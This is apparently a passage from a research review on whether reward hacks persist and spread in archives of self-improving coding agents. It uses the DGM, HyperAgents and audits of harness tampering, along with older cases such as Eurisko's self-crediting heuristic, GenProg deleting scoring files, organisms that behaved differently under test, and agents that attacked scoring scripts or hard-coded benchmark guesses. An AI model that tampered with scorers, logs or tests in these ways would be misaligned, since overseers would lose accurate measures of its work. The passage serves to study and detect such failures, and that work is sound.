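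The finding is useful, but the pooled estimate predicts only another benchmark score. If a hack raised every descendant's score to 0.9, the estimate would predict those scores very well, and the hacked variant would look like an excellent parent. The proof that perfect knowledge of a clade's promise is enough to imitate a Gödel machine has the same limitation, because it assumes that performance on the evaluation tasks measures an agent's usefulness.

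The HGM did find slightly better agents in the direct comparison, where each system had a budget of 800 tests. Its final agent solved 34 of the 60 tasks (56.7%), and the DGM's solved 32 (53.3%). SICA's solved 30 (50.0%), but its run hit repeated errors after 360 tests. A longer run gives better evidence of real improvement because its final agent was tested on tasks that had played no part in the search. It solved 40.1% of them, compared with 34.8% for the initial agent.

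### The case for keeping an archive

The main reason to accept an archive's risks is that it seems to produce better agents. In the DGM's ablations (runs with one part removed or changed), the full system outperformed versions that always edited the best variant or always edited the latest one. On SWE-bench, only 32.5% of the children in the latest-only run could edit code, compared with 51.3% in the full run.

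In the ablations, always editing the latest variant reached 23.0% on SWE-bench. Always editing the best variant reached 39.7%, because the system could return to an older variant when every newer one was worse. Sometimes editing variants that weren't the best raised the score further, to 50.0%. An archive alone isn't sufficient, since the best variant reached only 39.0% when the first agent made all the edits with the same archive and selection rule.

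Chance could explain some of this, but probably not all. Zhang and colleagues ran the full DGM three times on Polyglot, and it averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The best-only rule scored 30.0% on the same benchmark, well outside that spread, although three runs are too few to measure the spread precisely.

Other systems provide some evidence that the top scorer is often the wrong parent. *Beneath the Surface* (2026) compared parents in four pools, each containing the final agents from four improvement methods, and used the same process to generate children from every parent. In every pool, the parent with the highest test score was not the one whose children improved most. Four pools is a small sample, and the result somewhat overstates the problem because a high-scoring parent has less room for improvement. A parent whose children improve a lot may still not produce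 the best child.

None of these comparisons included a count of hacks, so a rule could look better just because it preserves more hacks that raise scores. However, the DGM's gains with other models and on other benchmarks suggest that much of its improvement is genuine.

### Do safer variants lose out?

Lin and colleagues argue in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* that selection weakens safety in two ways. An exploit in an agent's code passes to all its descendants, and the variants that exploit the scorer best leave the most descendants. Variants with safety checks also tend to be slower or refuse some actions, so they get outcompeted and disappear. They expect a lineage to be most likely to lose its safety properties irreversibly during selection. They also point out that safety code in the DGM has no more protection from editing than any other code.

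The claim about exploits fits the worked example well, except for the word "all", because edits can delete a hack by accident. With a model like gpt-oss-120b, they might do so very often.

The claim about safety checks fits the DGM less well. Its score is based on solved tasks, not speed or cost, so a check that only slows the agent down doesn't lower the score unless the agent runs out of time. A check that prevents a variant from solving some tasks does put it at a disadvantage. Solving 2 fewer of 60 tasks, for example, would lower a score of 0.50 to 0.47 and reduce the variant's weight by about 17%. That reduction could add up over a long run, but it would not eliminate the variant, which the DGM would keep in any case.

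Lin and colleagues also describe a tipping point: harmful variants stay contained until they cross a threshold, then take over. The DGM's formula has no such threshold. A hack that raises scores has an advantage as soon as it appears, and its share grows gradually if it happens to be drawn as a parent often enough. The moving midpoint in *Hyperagents* comes closer to a tipping point, because hacked variants gain a much larger advantage once their scores determine the midpoint used to judge all the variants.

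Lin and colleagues argue that selection has this effect, but they did not measure it in DGM runs. They planted attacks in two other agent frameworks and showed that harmful content can persist there. A separate survey, *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), warns against treating such results as evidence of how often agents drift without an attacker, and finds that existing work hasn't established this rate.

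One defense of archives is that they keep the clean ancestors. In the worked example, the ten honest variants still have 54.8% of the selection weight after the hacked variant has had four children, so the next parent is more likely to be honest than hacked.

The reply becomes weaker as the hacked clade grows. If the clade reached 20 variants while the honest ones had no more children, the honest share would fall to between 21% and 33%, depending on the shape of the hacked family tree. Old ancestors with low scores are much less likely to be selected. If the archive in the example also contained the first agent, with a score of 0.2 and five working children, that agent would have about a 0.09% chance of selection per draw. Over 80 draws at that rate, the program would have only a 7% chance of picking it at least once.

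With an archive, people therefore have a much better chance of recovering from a hack than the search does on its own. Nothing in the search favours an ancestor for being clean, and the formula usually favours a hacked descendant with a higher score. A researcher who knows about the hack can go straight to the last clean variant or exclude the hacked clade from selection.

The researcher has to find the hack first. Lin and colleagues warn that a safety check can weaken so gradually that no single edit looks suspicious, and they recommend comparing agents with ancestors many generations back. The archive makes this comparison possible by keeping those ancestors.

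## What happened to exploits in earlier evolutionary and novelty-seeking systems?

Rainbow Teaming, a 2024 system, helps developers find a language model's weak points by searching for prompts that make it give unsafe answers. Its archive, built with MAP-Elites, once filled up with entries that had fooled its scorer. Mikayel Samvelyan, who worked on the system, describes the failure in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of mostly first-hand accounts.

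The scorer was a reward model, a second neural network that estimated how likely an answer was to be unsafe. The search stored the prompts whose answers got the highest estimates and altered them to make new ones. Some of the new prompts were so unusual that the reward model rated safe answers to them as unsafe. MAP-Elites keeps only the highest-scoring entry in each niche, so these false successes could replace real ones, and the search then altered them to make more prompts.

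The team replaced the score with a judge that compares candidates, which Samvelyan says was more resilient. He gives no figures and doesn't explain why it helped. One likely reason is that, with scoring, a single misreading can give an entry a near-perfect score that no genuine entry can beat. A judge that compares the safe answer directly with the unsafe one should be less likely to make that mistake. But this judge can presumably be exploited too, and changing the judge doesn't remove entries already stored, which stay until a challenger beats them or somebody rescores them.

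### The program that deleted the answers

An exploit can also raise scores across a population without any program inheriting it. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), an earlier collection of the same kind, describes a case from GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software by evolving changes to its code. In one set of experiments, the researchers scored each program by how closely its output matched the correct output, which they had stored in text files.

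After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores, although they were still broken. One program had deleted files that the scoring code checked when it tested a program. The code gave full marks when those files were missing, so every program tested after that also got a perfect score.

The other programs could receive false scores without containing any hacked code, so removing the program that deleted the files, along with its descendants, would not have corrected those scores. The deletion gave that program no advantage, since the others benefited equally, but selection could no longer tell a good repair from a bad one. To recover, the researchers would have had to restore the files and retest every program scored since the deletion. An archive of agents has the same weakness if one variant can change files that the scorer uses for the others.

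GenProg also produced a hack that could be inherited. When used to repair a sorting program, it made the program always return an empty list, which passed the tests because an empty list has nothing out of order. Lehman and colleagues report that GenProg found real repairs after researchers changed the scoring or banned the offending behaviour.

### Organisms that behaved differently under test

Charles Ofria needed two attempts to fix an experiment with digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves. He wanted to study how they evolve to withstand harmful mutations, so he had to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster, which they could do by completing certain computing tasks. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it copied faster than its parent.

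Copying rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs. They seemed inactive in the test but copied quickly outside it. Their offspring inherited both traits.

Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment. This helped, but rates kept rising because the organisms now performed the tasks only some of the time. In a simple model, an organism that performs a task with probability p passes the test with probability 1 − p and benefits afterwards with probability p. It does both with probability p(1 − p), which is highest when p is one half.

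Auditing only one run of each variant has the same problem. If a variant cheats in half its runs, there is a 50% chance that the audited run contains no cheating. With ten independent runs, the chance that none contains cheating falls to about one in a thousand.

Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each lineage and deleting any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors. This probably worked because the organisms no longer had a separate test to recognise. Ofria could use this rule because he wanted no improvement in copying at all. An agent archive exists to produce variants that outperform their ancestors, so its designers can't delete all of them. They can use the same lineage records to find sudden jumps in score that deserve a closer look.

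### Eurisko's self-crediting rule

Eurisko, a program from the early 1980s, is closer to a self-modifying agent. It applied heuristics, or rules of thumb for finding new ideas, and could apply them to one another to create new ones. Each heuristic had a Worth between 0 and 1000, which Eurisko used along with other factors to choose between them.

Douglas Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) reports that H59, one of the first heuristics the program created, quickly reached a Worth of nearly 999. Lenat and his colleagues couldn't see what was so good about it, so they watched it run. They found that whenever Eurisko made a conjecture of high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

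Like node 114 in the DGM, H59 got its score from a record it could edit. Lenat doesn't say whether Eurisko created other heuristics from H59. It could have, because one of Eurisko's rules recommended generalising any operation that had often succeeded, and H59 had a long record of false successes.

Lenat found this kind of cheating hard to prevent because the heuristics could edit all of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard he added. He eventually set aside a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the program could not modify. Eurisko probably lost little as a result. Lenat had made its control code editable in the hope that the program would improve itself, but he says its attempts always led to bugs. A present-day agent that can usefully edit its own improvement procedure would lose more if researchers locked that code.

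Eurisko is weaker evidence about what happens without supervision, because Lenat checked it often enough that a conspicuous hack had little time to spread. While it was designing fleets for a war game, he reviewed its results after every 12 hours or so of computing, deleted heuristics he thought were bad and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the winning fleet and Eurisko 40%.

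### What remains after a fix

Removing the reward for an exploit doesn't always remove the exploit. The best evidence is an experiment on cooperation that Lehman and colleagues also describe. Digital organisms in a system called Aevol could release a molecule that helped their neighbours but reduced their own fitness. The researchers lowered this fitness penalty, which let the trait evolve, and then raised the penalty again.

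Most populations quickly lost all the genes for the molecule. Some kept them, even when the researchers repeated the second stage many times from the same starting population. In these populations, the genes often overlapped with essential ones, so that the same stretch of DNA encoded both. A mutation that removed the disadvantageous trait would usually also have destroyed something the organism needed.

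A hack in an agent's code can be protected in the same way, even after it starts to lower the score. A language model should be able to separate the hack from the useful code more easily than random mutation can, since it can rewrite a whole function at once. But something has to prompt it to do so, such as a failed test that points to the hack.

Eurisko kept general lessons from a war game after the rules changed. Its fleet won a national tournament in 1981 by exploiting loopholes. Under one rule, for instance, a hit reduced a ship's crew to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. The organisers then changed the rules, which made many of its best designs illegal or useless. Lenat says most of its general heuristics about the game still held, and a very different fleet won in 1982.

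He doesn't regard this as cheating, because the aim was to win the game. But if the game had been used to score real naval designs, correcting its rules would have removed particular exploits while leaving the lessons that helped find new ones. Agents in an archive could keep similar lessons in their prompts or memory after researchers correct a scorer.

An exploit may also disappear because honest behaviour starts to earn more reward. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent trained to play Minecraft, where players make tools from raw materials. The agent earned its reward through a glitch that made an item appear without being crafted. The fake item couldn't be used to make anything else, so the agent never reached the larger rewards that came later. A version first trained on recordings of the opening minutes of human play avoided this problem. They suggest that an agent which often reaches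 the later rewards will give up the glitch. This is plausible, but it requires the hack to interfere with something else the scorer rewards, and a hack like node 114's, which passes the whole test, doesn't.

### Why novelty search doesn't reward a high score

Selection by score can lead a search towards an exploit and keep it there. When Karl Sims selected simulated creatures for speed over land in the 1990s, they evolved to be tall and fall over, because falling gave them a high average speed. Slightly taller creatures scored slightly better, so selection kept favouring height, which did not lead towards walking. Sims had to let the creatures settle before measuring their speed.

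Lehman and Stanley call an objective deceptive when pursuing higher scores can lead the search away from the goal. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* argues that the more ambitious the goal, the less useful the score is as a guide to reaching it. An exploit is an extreme case of deception, because the score keeps rising while the search gets no closer to the goal.

Novelty search selects candidates for how different their behaviour is, not for their score, so an exploit can lose its advantage as more candidates repeat it. Suppose novelty is the average distance to the 3 nearest neighbours, and a new exploit produces behaviour at a distance of 9 from everything seen so far. The first candidate to use it has a novelty of 9. If the archive stores every candidate, the second one with the same behaviour has a novelty of (0 + 9 + 9)/3 = 6, the third has 3 and the fourth has 0. If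 selection used the score instead, the fourth would rank as high as the first.

The exploit stays in the archive but no longer attracts further search. This protection ends when somebody has to choose an agent to use. If they choose by the inflated score, they will pick the agent that uses the exploit. Lehman and Stanley's maze didn't have this problem, because it was easy to check whether a robot had reached the exit. Checking whether an agent has become better at programming in general is much harder.

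### How a measure of novelty can be gamed

A measure of behaviour can also have loopholes. Peter Whidden found one while training an agent to play the video game Pokémon Red. To encourage exploration, he stored small versions of the screens the agent had seen and rewarded it for any screen that wasn't close to a stored one. The agent left its first room as intended but then stayed in one part of the starting town, where animated water, flowers and moving characters kept producing new screens.

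Whidden raised the threshold for counting a screen as new, and the agent then explored the rest of the map. The threshold has to be larger than the meaningless variation but smaller than the differences that matter. Setting it is fairly easy when the variation comes from a few animated flowers, but could be much harder for coding agents, whose logs vary from run to run even when nothing important has changed.

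A candidate can also influence the program that describes its behaviour. ACES, a system by Pourcel and others, generates programming puzzles and sorts them into an archive by the skills they require. One language model writes each puzzle, and another reads it and labels the skills. In a test that started with only three puzzles, the first model began adding comments listing skills the code didn't need, and the second model copied these skills into its labels. Most of the archive's niches filled up, so it appeared to contain a wide variety of puzzles, although much of it was simple, unrelated code.

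The researchers solved this by showing the labelling model the code without its comments. An archive of agents would need a similar precaution if it sorted variants by their own descriptions of what they do.

Some exploits survive because they have a niche to themselves. Lehman and colleagues describe a six-legged robot for which MAP-Elites collected ways of walking, sorted by how much of the time each foot touched the ground. The researchers expected the niche for no foot contact to stay empty, but the search found a robot that flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. This was harmless, and arguably a valid solution, but ordinary walking could never have displaced it because gaits that use the feet belong in other niches. A harmful exploit with unusual enough behaviour would be just as hard to displace, and would remain available as a parent.

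### An early warning about open-ended search

Some of the researchers behind these methods discussed the safety problem well before the DGM. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, separate three things that can come apart:

- The ideal objective is what the experimenter wants, including the unstated wish that nothing harmful happens.
- The explicit incentives are what the algorithm actually selects for.
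- The agent incentives are what the resulting agents pursue, if they can learn.

In an ordinary search, the explicit incentive is usually a direct translation of the goal, such as accuracy for an image classifier, whereas in open-ended search it is often a guess about what conditions will eventually produce something useful. Ecoffet and colleagues argue that this indirectness makes the outcome harder to control. They also see a conflict between safety and the purpose of the search, because tight constraints may prevent the discoveries that make it worthwhile.

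The DGM falls between the two kinds of search. Its preference for high scores, which node 114's hack exploited, is a fairly direct incentive, while its preference for variants with few children is an indirect one.

Ecoffet and colleagues offer arguments and research questions, but no experiment measuring how often open-ended search goes wrong. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) develops the argument and warns that constraints that work early in a run may fail later. Ofria's organisms, which got around two versions of the same test, are an example.

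### What carries over to language-model agents

Programs written by language models have exploited their scorers in much the same way as GenProg's did. One example is FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that evolves programs to solve mathematical problems. Alex Novikov, who worked on it, told Dharna and colleagues that some programs altered their own inputs. FunSearch also found where the computer's memory held the correct answer and changed it to one that was easier to match. Novikov thinks that running code written by a language model to check whether the code is correct is "particularly prone to reward hacking". He doesn't say how long these programs lasted or whether others descended from them.

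Random mutation has to find an exploit by chance, often through a series of small steps that each survive selection. A language model can read the code, infer what a check depends on and write the whole exploit in one edit. An exploit is therefore more likely to recur when a language model writes the edits, even after researchers have deleted every agent that carries it.

Dharna and colleagues go further and say that such models "supercharge" the old failures. Their cases show that the failures still happen and can take more sophisticated forms, but not that exploits have become more common, because nobody collected the cases in a way that would measure how often exploits occur. Lehman and colleagues chose their stories from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection. Both collections also leave out exploits that nobody noticed, which are the most likely to have survived.

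When researchers let digital organisms evolve their own mutation rate, evolution turned mutation off, because most mutations are harmful in the short run. This result may matter more as agents gain control over how they improve. An agent that can edit its own improvement procedure might similarly do well by making only trivial changes, and its children would then keep its score and any hack that produced it. Lehman and colleagues say evolution doesn't turn mutation off when selection isn't forced to focus on short-term gains. An archive that sometimes breeds from lower-scoring variants may therefore be less prone to this problem than a search that always edits the best one.

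## Do hacks persist in the recorded runs of self-improving agents?

Wang and colleagues audited the public records of five AI systems, including the DGM, to measure how often hacks occur and how long they last. A language model read each recorded code change and flagged every edit that looked like harness tampering. The researchers then identified which flagged edits were in the ancestry of each run's best agent.

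The model flagged edits in all five systems. In the two with the longest runs, some flagged edits entered the lineage within the first 10 iterations, and Wang and colleagues count them as still active in the final agent, after 80 to 100 iterations. This is the most direct evidence so far that hacks persist, but the strength of that evidence depends on what the model flagged and how often it was wrong.

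### What the audit counts as tampering

Wang and colleagues give each case two labels. One is the functional role, meaning the job that the affected code does:

- Execution code loads, configures or runs a variant.
- Evaluation code turns a variant's output into a score or judgement.
- Selection code decides which variants to keep or build on.
- Recording code writes down versions, results and decisions.
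- Propagation code passes variants, records or memories to later iterations.

The other label is the obligation that the edit violates. The table illustrates each of the seven with an invented example.

| Obligation | Example of a violation |
|---|---|
| Measurement validity | A "success rate" covers only the tasks that the agent finished |
| Representational fidelity | The program computes an accuracy of 0.4 and saves 1.0 |
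| Procedural integrity | The program accepts a variant without the required retest |
| Authorization and access boundaries | The agent reads answers that it has no permission to see |
| Protected artifact and state integrity | An edit changes a test file that has to stay fixed |
| Provenance and source attribution | The log credits one variant with another's result |
| Required-set completeness | The program drops failed tasks before it computes an average |

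Node 114's removal of the hallucination markers would presumably fall under the "recording" category, but the audit covered only each system's main runs, so it probably left out that experiment.

A change can count as harness tampering even if it was unintentional and didn't raise the score, so the labels also cover ordinary bugs, such as accidentally losing some log entries while tidying up code. The number of findings could therefore be much larger than the number of reward hacks.

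### How good was the auditor?

Real code changes don't come with labels showing which edits are tampering, so Wang and colleagues planted tampered edits of their own. They took recorded changes from three of the systems and had OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol add one to five pairs of edits to each. Each pair had a tampered edit and a benign one, written for the same place in the code and with the same apparent purpose. Without the benign edits, an auditor could have scored well by recognising Sol's style or by flagging anything that touched a score.

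They then tested eight language models as auditors. In the easier test, the auditor judged specific lines. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was right 90.4% of the time, and GPT 5.6 Luna, a cheaper relative of Sol, was right 89.6% of the time. The harder test was closer to a real audit because the auditor had to find the tampered lines in the whole change. Sol found 86.7% of the planted tampering and flagged 9.3% of the benign edits. Luna found 74.9% and flagged 6.3%.

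Wang and colleagues used Luna to audit the real runs, mainly because it was cheaper. The harder test cost about $8 with Luna and $244 with Sol. The results depend heavily on the auditor. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash found only 24.8% of the planted tampering and flagged 0.2% of the benign edits, so it would probably have reported far less tampering in the same runs.

Luna was less reliable at explaining what was wrong. It found the planted tampering and named the right role in 40.2% of cases, and found it and named the right obligation in 46.0%. Among the edits it found, it named the right role only a little more than half the time.

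The test is also limited because Sol wrote the tampering and Luna comes from the same family of models, so they may share an idea of what tampering looks like. Claude Opus 5 did about as well as Sol, which suggests that this wasn't a large advantage, and Wang and colleagues based Sol's instructions on real examples they had found by hand. But results on planted edits can't show how well Luna detects kinds of tampering that Sol didn't produce.

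### How often did it flag real changes?

Two of the five systems are the DGM and its successor from *Hyperagents*, which Wang and colleagues call HyperAgents. In ADAS, a fixed agent programs new agents and keeps them in an archive. AFlow searches for better workflows, programs that combine several calls to a language model. ScientistOne, which Wang and colleagues included as a borderline case, is an automated research system whose agents edit the files of a research task, not their own harness.

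| System | Iterations with at least one flagged edit | Flagged edits per iteration | Average number carried by the final best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | Unknown |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 5.2 |
| DGM | 63.1% | 1.18 | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 0.3 |

The kind of tampering also differed between systems. In the DGM, 30% of the findings concerned recording, and the most common violations were records that didn't match events (27%) and missing items (22%). In ADAS, 42% of the findings concerned execution. Almost half of AFlow's findings involved results or versions with the wrong source. Luna often mislabelled the planted edits, so these breakdowns are only a rough guide.

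### What HyperAgents could edit

*Hyperagents* makes the improvement procedure editable by putting two agents in one program. The task agent performs the benchmark tasks, and the meta agent edits the program, including its own code. The first meta agent gets little more than an instruction to modify any part of the codebase, the location of earlier evaluation results, and the number of iterations left.

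In runs of 100 iterations, the system worked on two tasks at once: predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and writing reward functions to train a simulated robot. Without being told to keep notes, some variants added a performance tracker and a memory file. In one entry, for example, a variant recorded which generation had the best balance of accepted and rejected papers and attributed a later drop to an overcorrection. Later variants used these notes to plan their edits.

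HyperAgents may inherit traits that are useful well beyond the original task. In one experiment, the researchers moved evolved agents to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. After 50 iterations, the best grader had improved by 0.630 on a scale from 0 to 1 with both the evolved task agent and the evolved meta agent, by 0.620 with only the evolved meta agent, and by 0.100 with only the evolved task agent. A hack in the meta agent might also carry over to new tasks, though the experiment didn't test this.

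Luna classed 59% of the HyperAgents findings as evaluation tampering, although *Hyperagents* lists the scorer, the task data and, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents among the parts that agents can't edit. The label probably also covers other code, because Wang and colleagues define a role by what code does, regardless of where it sits. For example, a variant's own performance tracker evaluates variants, even though the official score comes from elsewhere. When the task is to judge papers, even the task agent's normal work might look like evaluation.

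A faulty tracker could still steer later edits in the wrong direction. But the 59% isn't evidence that agents reached the official scorer, and much of the improvement in these runs seems to be real. On papers the agents never saw during the search, the best agents had a median accuracy of 0.710. The first agent scored 0.0, although that was because it didn't give its answers in the required format.

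### How many of the flags could be false?

A false-flag rate of 6.3% per edit sounds low. But one change can contain many edits, and a single false flag is enough for the whole iteration to count as tampered. If Luna's errors are independent, the chance that it flags a clean change with k edits is

1 − (1 − 0.063)ᵏ.

The chance of at least one false flag is 27.8% for a change with five edits and 17.7% for one with three. These figures are close to the rates for ScientistOne (29.6%) and AFlow (18.3%), so false flags could account for all the findings in those two systems.

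False flags are a less plausible explanation for the other rates. A typical change would need about 15 edits for false flags alone to produce the DGM's 63.1%, and about 29 to produce the ADAS rate. Luna also misses a quarter of planted tampering, which lowers the measured rate. The next table corrects the DGM's figure for both kinds of error, assuming that each tampered change contains exactly one tampered edit and that Luna is as accurate on real edits as on planted ones.

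| Edits per change | Clean changes flagged | Tampered changes flagged | Implied share of DGM iterations with tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 27.8% | 80.7% | 67% |
| 10 | 47.8% | 86.0% | 40% |
| 15 | 62.3% | 89.9% | 3% |

Hacks may appear in as many as two thirds of iterations or in almost none, depending on a number that the paper's main text doesn't give. Even the ranking of the systems is uncertain, because Luna has more chances to raise a false flag when a system makes larger changes.

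These calculations may understate the audit's reliability. Luna's false flags probably cluster in certain kinds of code, in which case fewer clean changes would get one. The planted benign edits were also in places where tampering could occur, so they may have been harder to judge than ordinary edits. On the other hand, the test ignored any false flags outside the planted edits. Wang and colleagues inspected a sample of Luna's predictions by hand, but the main text doesn't report how many were correct, which would be more informative than any calculation from planted edits.

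### What does persistence mean here?

To measure persistence, Wang and colleagues took the best agent at each iteration, followed its parent links back to the start, and counted the findings in that lineage. They couldn't do this for ADAS, whose public records don't show which agent came from which. Some final agents had no flagged edits in their ancestry, including AFlow's on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems.

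They connect the result to a wider concern that integrity failures in self-improving agents can build up from one iteration to the next, citing works including *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026). The audit fits that concern because it shows that flagged edits aren't confined to branches that the search later abandons, though it doesn't show that the search favours those edits.

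The DGM's average is also based on very few agents. The reported totals imply that Luna read about 141 DGM iterations, which roughly matches the two main runs of 80 iterations each. If those are the runs it read, the average of 3.5 comes from two final agents with seven flagged edits between them. False flags persist in a lineage as easily as real tampering, and a lineage with 56 clean edits would have about 3.5 false flags on average.

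Surviving 80 iterations is also limited evidence of persistence, because a flagged edit from iteration 8 could reach the final agent through just a few rewrites. Each iteration of the search extends only some lineages. Node 114, for instance, appeared late in its run after only two edits.

It is also unclear how many of the flagged lines were still in the final agent's code. Wang and colleagues describe the findings as active, but in describing their method they don't explain how they checked whether a later edit had removed or repaired the code. This matters because models differ greatly in how much inherited code they preserve, as Li and colleagues found.

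A comparison with harmless edits would have helped most, because any early edit in the winning lineage will tend to last. If tampering helps variants win, flagged edits should be more common in winning lineages than elsewhere, but the published averages don't show this. At the DGM's overall rate of 1.18 flagged edits per iteration, about three steps would produce the average of 3.5 found in its winning lineages. At HyperAgents' overall rate, about five and a half steps would produce its average of 5.2. If the winning lineages were longer than these estimates, they contained fewer flagged edits per step than the runs as a whole.

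The number of flagged edits can grow without agents cheating more often. In one lineage described in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, the rate of cheating fell as the agent evolved.

### Did the archive make a difference?

The final agents of HyperAgents and the DGM carried the most flagged edits. Both systems use archives, but the archives may not be the cause, because these systems also had the longest runs, and a longer run leaves more time for edits to accumulate. They ran for 80 to 100 iterations, compared with 20 or fewer for short-run systems such as AFlow. The systems also differ in their tasks, their models and how much of the code an agent can change. Comparing agents that are the same number of edits from the start would remove the effect of run length, but not the other differences.

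The DGM's latest-only run and a similar experiment in *Hyperagents* would be better comparisons, but Wang and colleagues excluded both. Auditing those runs could show whether archives preserve more tampering than a search that keeps only one agent.

An archive might well leave fewer flagged edits in an agent's ancestry than a latest-only search. In the DGM's latest-only run, 32.5% of children could edit code, which implies 26 working variants over 80 iterations, each descended from all the previous ones. If these variants had the main runs' rate of 1.18 flagged edits each, the last would have about 31 in its ancestry. The final agents of the main runs averaged 3.5. A search with an archive can go back to early agents, so it can reach a good one in fewer steps.

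### The hard-coding that the DGM's own review didn't find

Zhang and colleagues found no memorised answers in their manual review. This is consistent with the audit, because memorising answers is a narrow kind of cheating. An inaccurate log entry, for example, would count in the audit but not in their search.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that the agents' gains on other benchmarks and with other models reflect general skill. The argument is convincing for SWE-bench but weaker for Polyglot. The best Polyglot agent, which evolved with OpenAI's o3-mini solving the tasks, raised that model's score from 14.2% to 30.7%. The same harness raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) only from 32.0% to 33.3%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 35.6% to 36.8%. The harness may have fixed problems specific to o3-mini, which wouldn't be cheating, but the results show that a large gain can depend on the conditions of the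 search.

A later experiment did find hard-coding in DGM variants. In *Harmony Harness*, Yu, Miculicich and colleagues (2026) ran the DGM's released code on SecRepoBench, where an agent fills in missing code in real C and C++ projects. The code has to pass the project's tests and block a known attack. The DGM combined the two results into one score and evolved its agents on 30 tasks. Yu and colleagues kept another 60 tasks hidden, half of them with types of crash that didn't occur in the first 30.

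They report "repeatedly" finding children with assumptions about the search tasks written into their code. One variant assumed that every bug was an attempt to read past the end of a block of memory in the code for decoding a particular text format. Another came with a series of fixes that assumed the bug was always an attempt to write past the end. A third assumed one specific mistake in the size of a memory block. The DGM kept these variants because their assumptions were right often enough on the search tasks.

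These guesses count as inheritable reward hacks, but a search for memorised answers could easily miss them. As Yu and colleagues describe them, none of the three variants had stored the answer to a particular task, and advice about a common type of bug looks like reasonable expertise.

On the search tasks, the DGM's selected agent blocked 76.7% of attacks, up from 56.7% before evolution. On the two sets of hidden tasks, the rate stayed at 66.7% for familiar types of crash and 46.7% for unfamiliar ones. Each set has 30 tasks, so the 20-point gain amounts to about six tasks, averaged over three runs.

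Yu and colleagues attribute the failure to transfer to the hard-coding. This is plausible, but they didn't rerun the agents without the hard-coded parts, and ordinary overfitting could produce the same pattern. All the other methods they tested also lost a large part of their security gain on unfamiliar crashes. Their own method, which includes a step for removing benchmark-specific assumptions, kept 20.0 of its 36.6 points. They don't report how many DGM variants contained hard-coded guesses or how many descendants those variants had, so the experiment shows that hard-coding happens in a DGM archive but not how far it spreads.

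### A perfect score on the search tasks

The most extreme result came from a version of Yu and colleagues' own system, which keeps a small set of current agents instead of a growing archive. In this version, the model that proposed changes could read the scorer's raw error messages, and the system accepted any child that passed at least as many functional tests as before. One variant scored 100% for code that both worked and blocked attacks, compared with 46.7% for the original agent on the same 30 tasks.

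Yu and colleagues read the winning agent's logs and found that its code wasn't secure. They don't explain exactly how it passed the tests. The test for each task may try only one known attack, so code could pass by blocking that attack without fixing the underlying weakness. Detailed error messages would make such a narrow fix easier to find.

The agent hadn't tampered with the scorer. The system ran each evaluation in an isolated container and restored the scoring files after every edit. In a separate test without these protections, the agent immediately targeted the scoring script, and the run again reported 100% on every measure. The protected run shows that an agent can get a worthless perfect score from an intact scorer that runs the code, as long as the search can keep adjusting to the same tasks.

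Yu and colleagues write that none of this variant's security carried over to other tasks, but their tables don't include its scores on the hidden tasks, so the evidence for this failure is their reading of its logs. The DGM's loss of its entire security gain is better documented, because they measured it on both hidden sets.

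## Can hacks pass between lineages and combine?

Because each DGM child has only one parent, a variant can inherit two hacks only if one arose in a descendant of the agent where the other arose. Some newer systems let an agent draw on several lineages at once. Their designers want to reuse useful code from dead-end branches, but hacks can pass between lineages in the same way.

Some newer systems let an agent draw on several lineages at once. Their designers want to reuse good code that would otherwise stay in a dead-end branch, but hacks can spread the same way.

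### Systems that draw on several lineages

*Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) describes the system closest to the DGM. Like the DGM, the system keeps an archive of self-modifying agents, but it selects two parents at a time. Before rewriting itself, each parent sees both parents' past code changes, task logs and test results.

Weng and colleagues identified nine tools that drove improvement on SWE-bench. The best agent from their group system had eight of them, while the best agent from a DGM run of similar size had five. The DGM run had found the other four, but in branches that its best agent did not descend from. The group system's best agent drew on 17 earlier agents, compared with 9 for the DGM's, and solved 71.0% of the tasks, compared with 56.7%.

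This is good evidence that features spread between lineages when agents share their histories. Weng and colleagues didn't count hacks, and nothing in the exchange separates a useful tool from a trick that raised the score. The largest gain they list for the best agent came from a patch described only as "Updated tests logic". The patch probably changed how the agent tests its own work, which would be legitimate, but an auditor would want to read it.

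Sharing can also spread repairs. When Weng and colleagues planted bugs in an agent, the group system fixed them in 1.4 iterations on average, while the DGM took 5. A hack that raises the score is less likely to be repaired this way, because it causes no failures to investigate.

*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (2024) describes ADAS, a method that prompts a model with the archive of agents discovered so far and instructs it to use what it learns from them in designing each new agent. Any earlier agent could therefore contribute a hack to the next one, and even a complete list of parents wouldn't show which agent the hack came from.

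Systems that evolve programs for a task, rather than editing themselves, often show the model a smaller selection. The prompt in *Progress over Points* (2025) contains a parent, some of the top programs and a random sample of the others, with their scores. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) shows the model five stored algorithms, always including the current best. While a hack has the best score there, the model sees it in every iteration, even when the parent comes from a clean lineage.

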